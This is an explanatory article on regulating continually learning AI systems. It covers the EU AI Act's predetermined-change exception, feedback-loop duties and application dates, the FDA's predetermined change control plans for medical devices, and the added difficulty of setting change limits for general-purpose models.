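Developers are free to ignore these designs, and Pacchiardi and colleagues think regulation will probably be needed. The EU's AI Act already has provisions for systems that keep learning. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

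The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Taken literally, this could require repeated assessments of a system that learns every day.

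According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, Article 43(4) makes an exception for changes to a learning system that the provider had already determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. These changes don't count as a substantial modification. The provider can therefore declare a range within which the system may change, instead of listing every possible history, and any history that keeps the system inside this range is acceptable. For a hiring tool, the range might be an accuracy of at least 90% and a gap of no more than three points between men and women. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, adds that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

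The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, describes learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. This could arguably include an assistant that changes its behaviour through stored notes while its weights stay frozen.

Article 15(4), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a learning system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. It sets no numerical limit on this risk. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the performance of new employees gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done.

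The EU postponed some of these rules in July 2026. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the part of the Act that includes Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't include the part that contains Article 43, so that part would keep the general date of 2 August 2026 given in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. In practice, Article 43(4) probably has little effect yet, because a conformity assessment checks whether a system meets requirements that don't apply until later.

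The amended law also generally exempts high-risk systems sold before the requirements apply, unless their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether months of learning would count as a change in design.

The Act also limits certificates from outside assessors to five years for regulated products and four for the listed uses. But providers of systems for most of the listed uses, including hiring tools, assess themselves, so they have no certificate that expires.

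CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider might define it broadly to avoid later assessments, but should then have to show that the system is safe throughout the range it covers. After a substantial modification, the EU's general guide to product rules doesn't require repeating tests on aspects the change didn't affect. That works for a machine with a new motor, but is harder to apply to a model in which training on one subject can change behaviour on others.

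A declared range for each system can also miss problems between systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert staff about a patient. An update covered by the first system's change plan makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those in its tests and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it.

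### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

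Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a manufacturer's plan for changes should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer should also explain whether a change will reach every device or differ between hospitals or patients. The plan therefore links each permitted change to a test that the new version must pass. This works well if the manufacturer retrains an image-reading device twice a year and checks it against scans with known diagnoses. It would take much more work for a device that changed separately for each patient, because every copy would need the test.

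### Why general-purpose models are harder

Declaring a range is easiest when a system has one purpose and a measurable result. A general-purpose assistant may write code for one user and discuss a bereavement with another, so no short list of measurements describes its acceptable behaviour. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment that defines an intended purpose, which leaves no baseline for judging later changes.

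The approach is more workable when someone adapts the assistant for a particular job. If a company builds a recruiting tool on top of a general model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess the tool for that purpose. It could then declare a range for it. But the company may not control how the underlying model learns, so the model's developer could move the tool outside that range without knowing.

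Some laws, including parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53, select models by the computing power used to train them. Wilf-Townsend argues that this criterion will become less reliable if models gain abilities during use. He also gives the example of an insurance agent whose ordinary work gradually teaches a model to discriminate illegally. The agent may not be able to recognise the change, and the developer, who has the expertise to do so, no longer controls the model.

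For a general-purpose model, a developer could declare limits on the learning process instead of on every possible use. It could specify the longest history a copy may accumulate, how often its state resets, which permissions its memory can never change, and how many probes it may fail before learning stops. A copy could still behave badly within these limits, but a regulator could check whether the developer had tested up to them. A copy that exceeded a limit could go back to its last tested snapshot until someone retested it.
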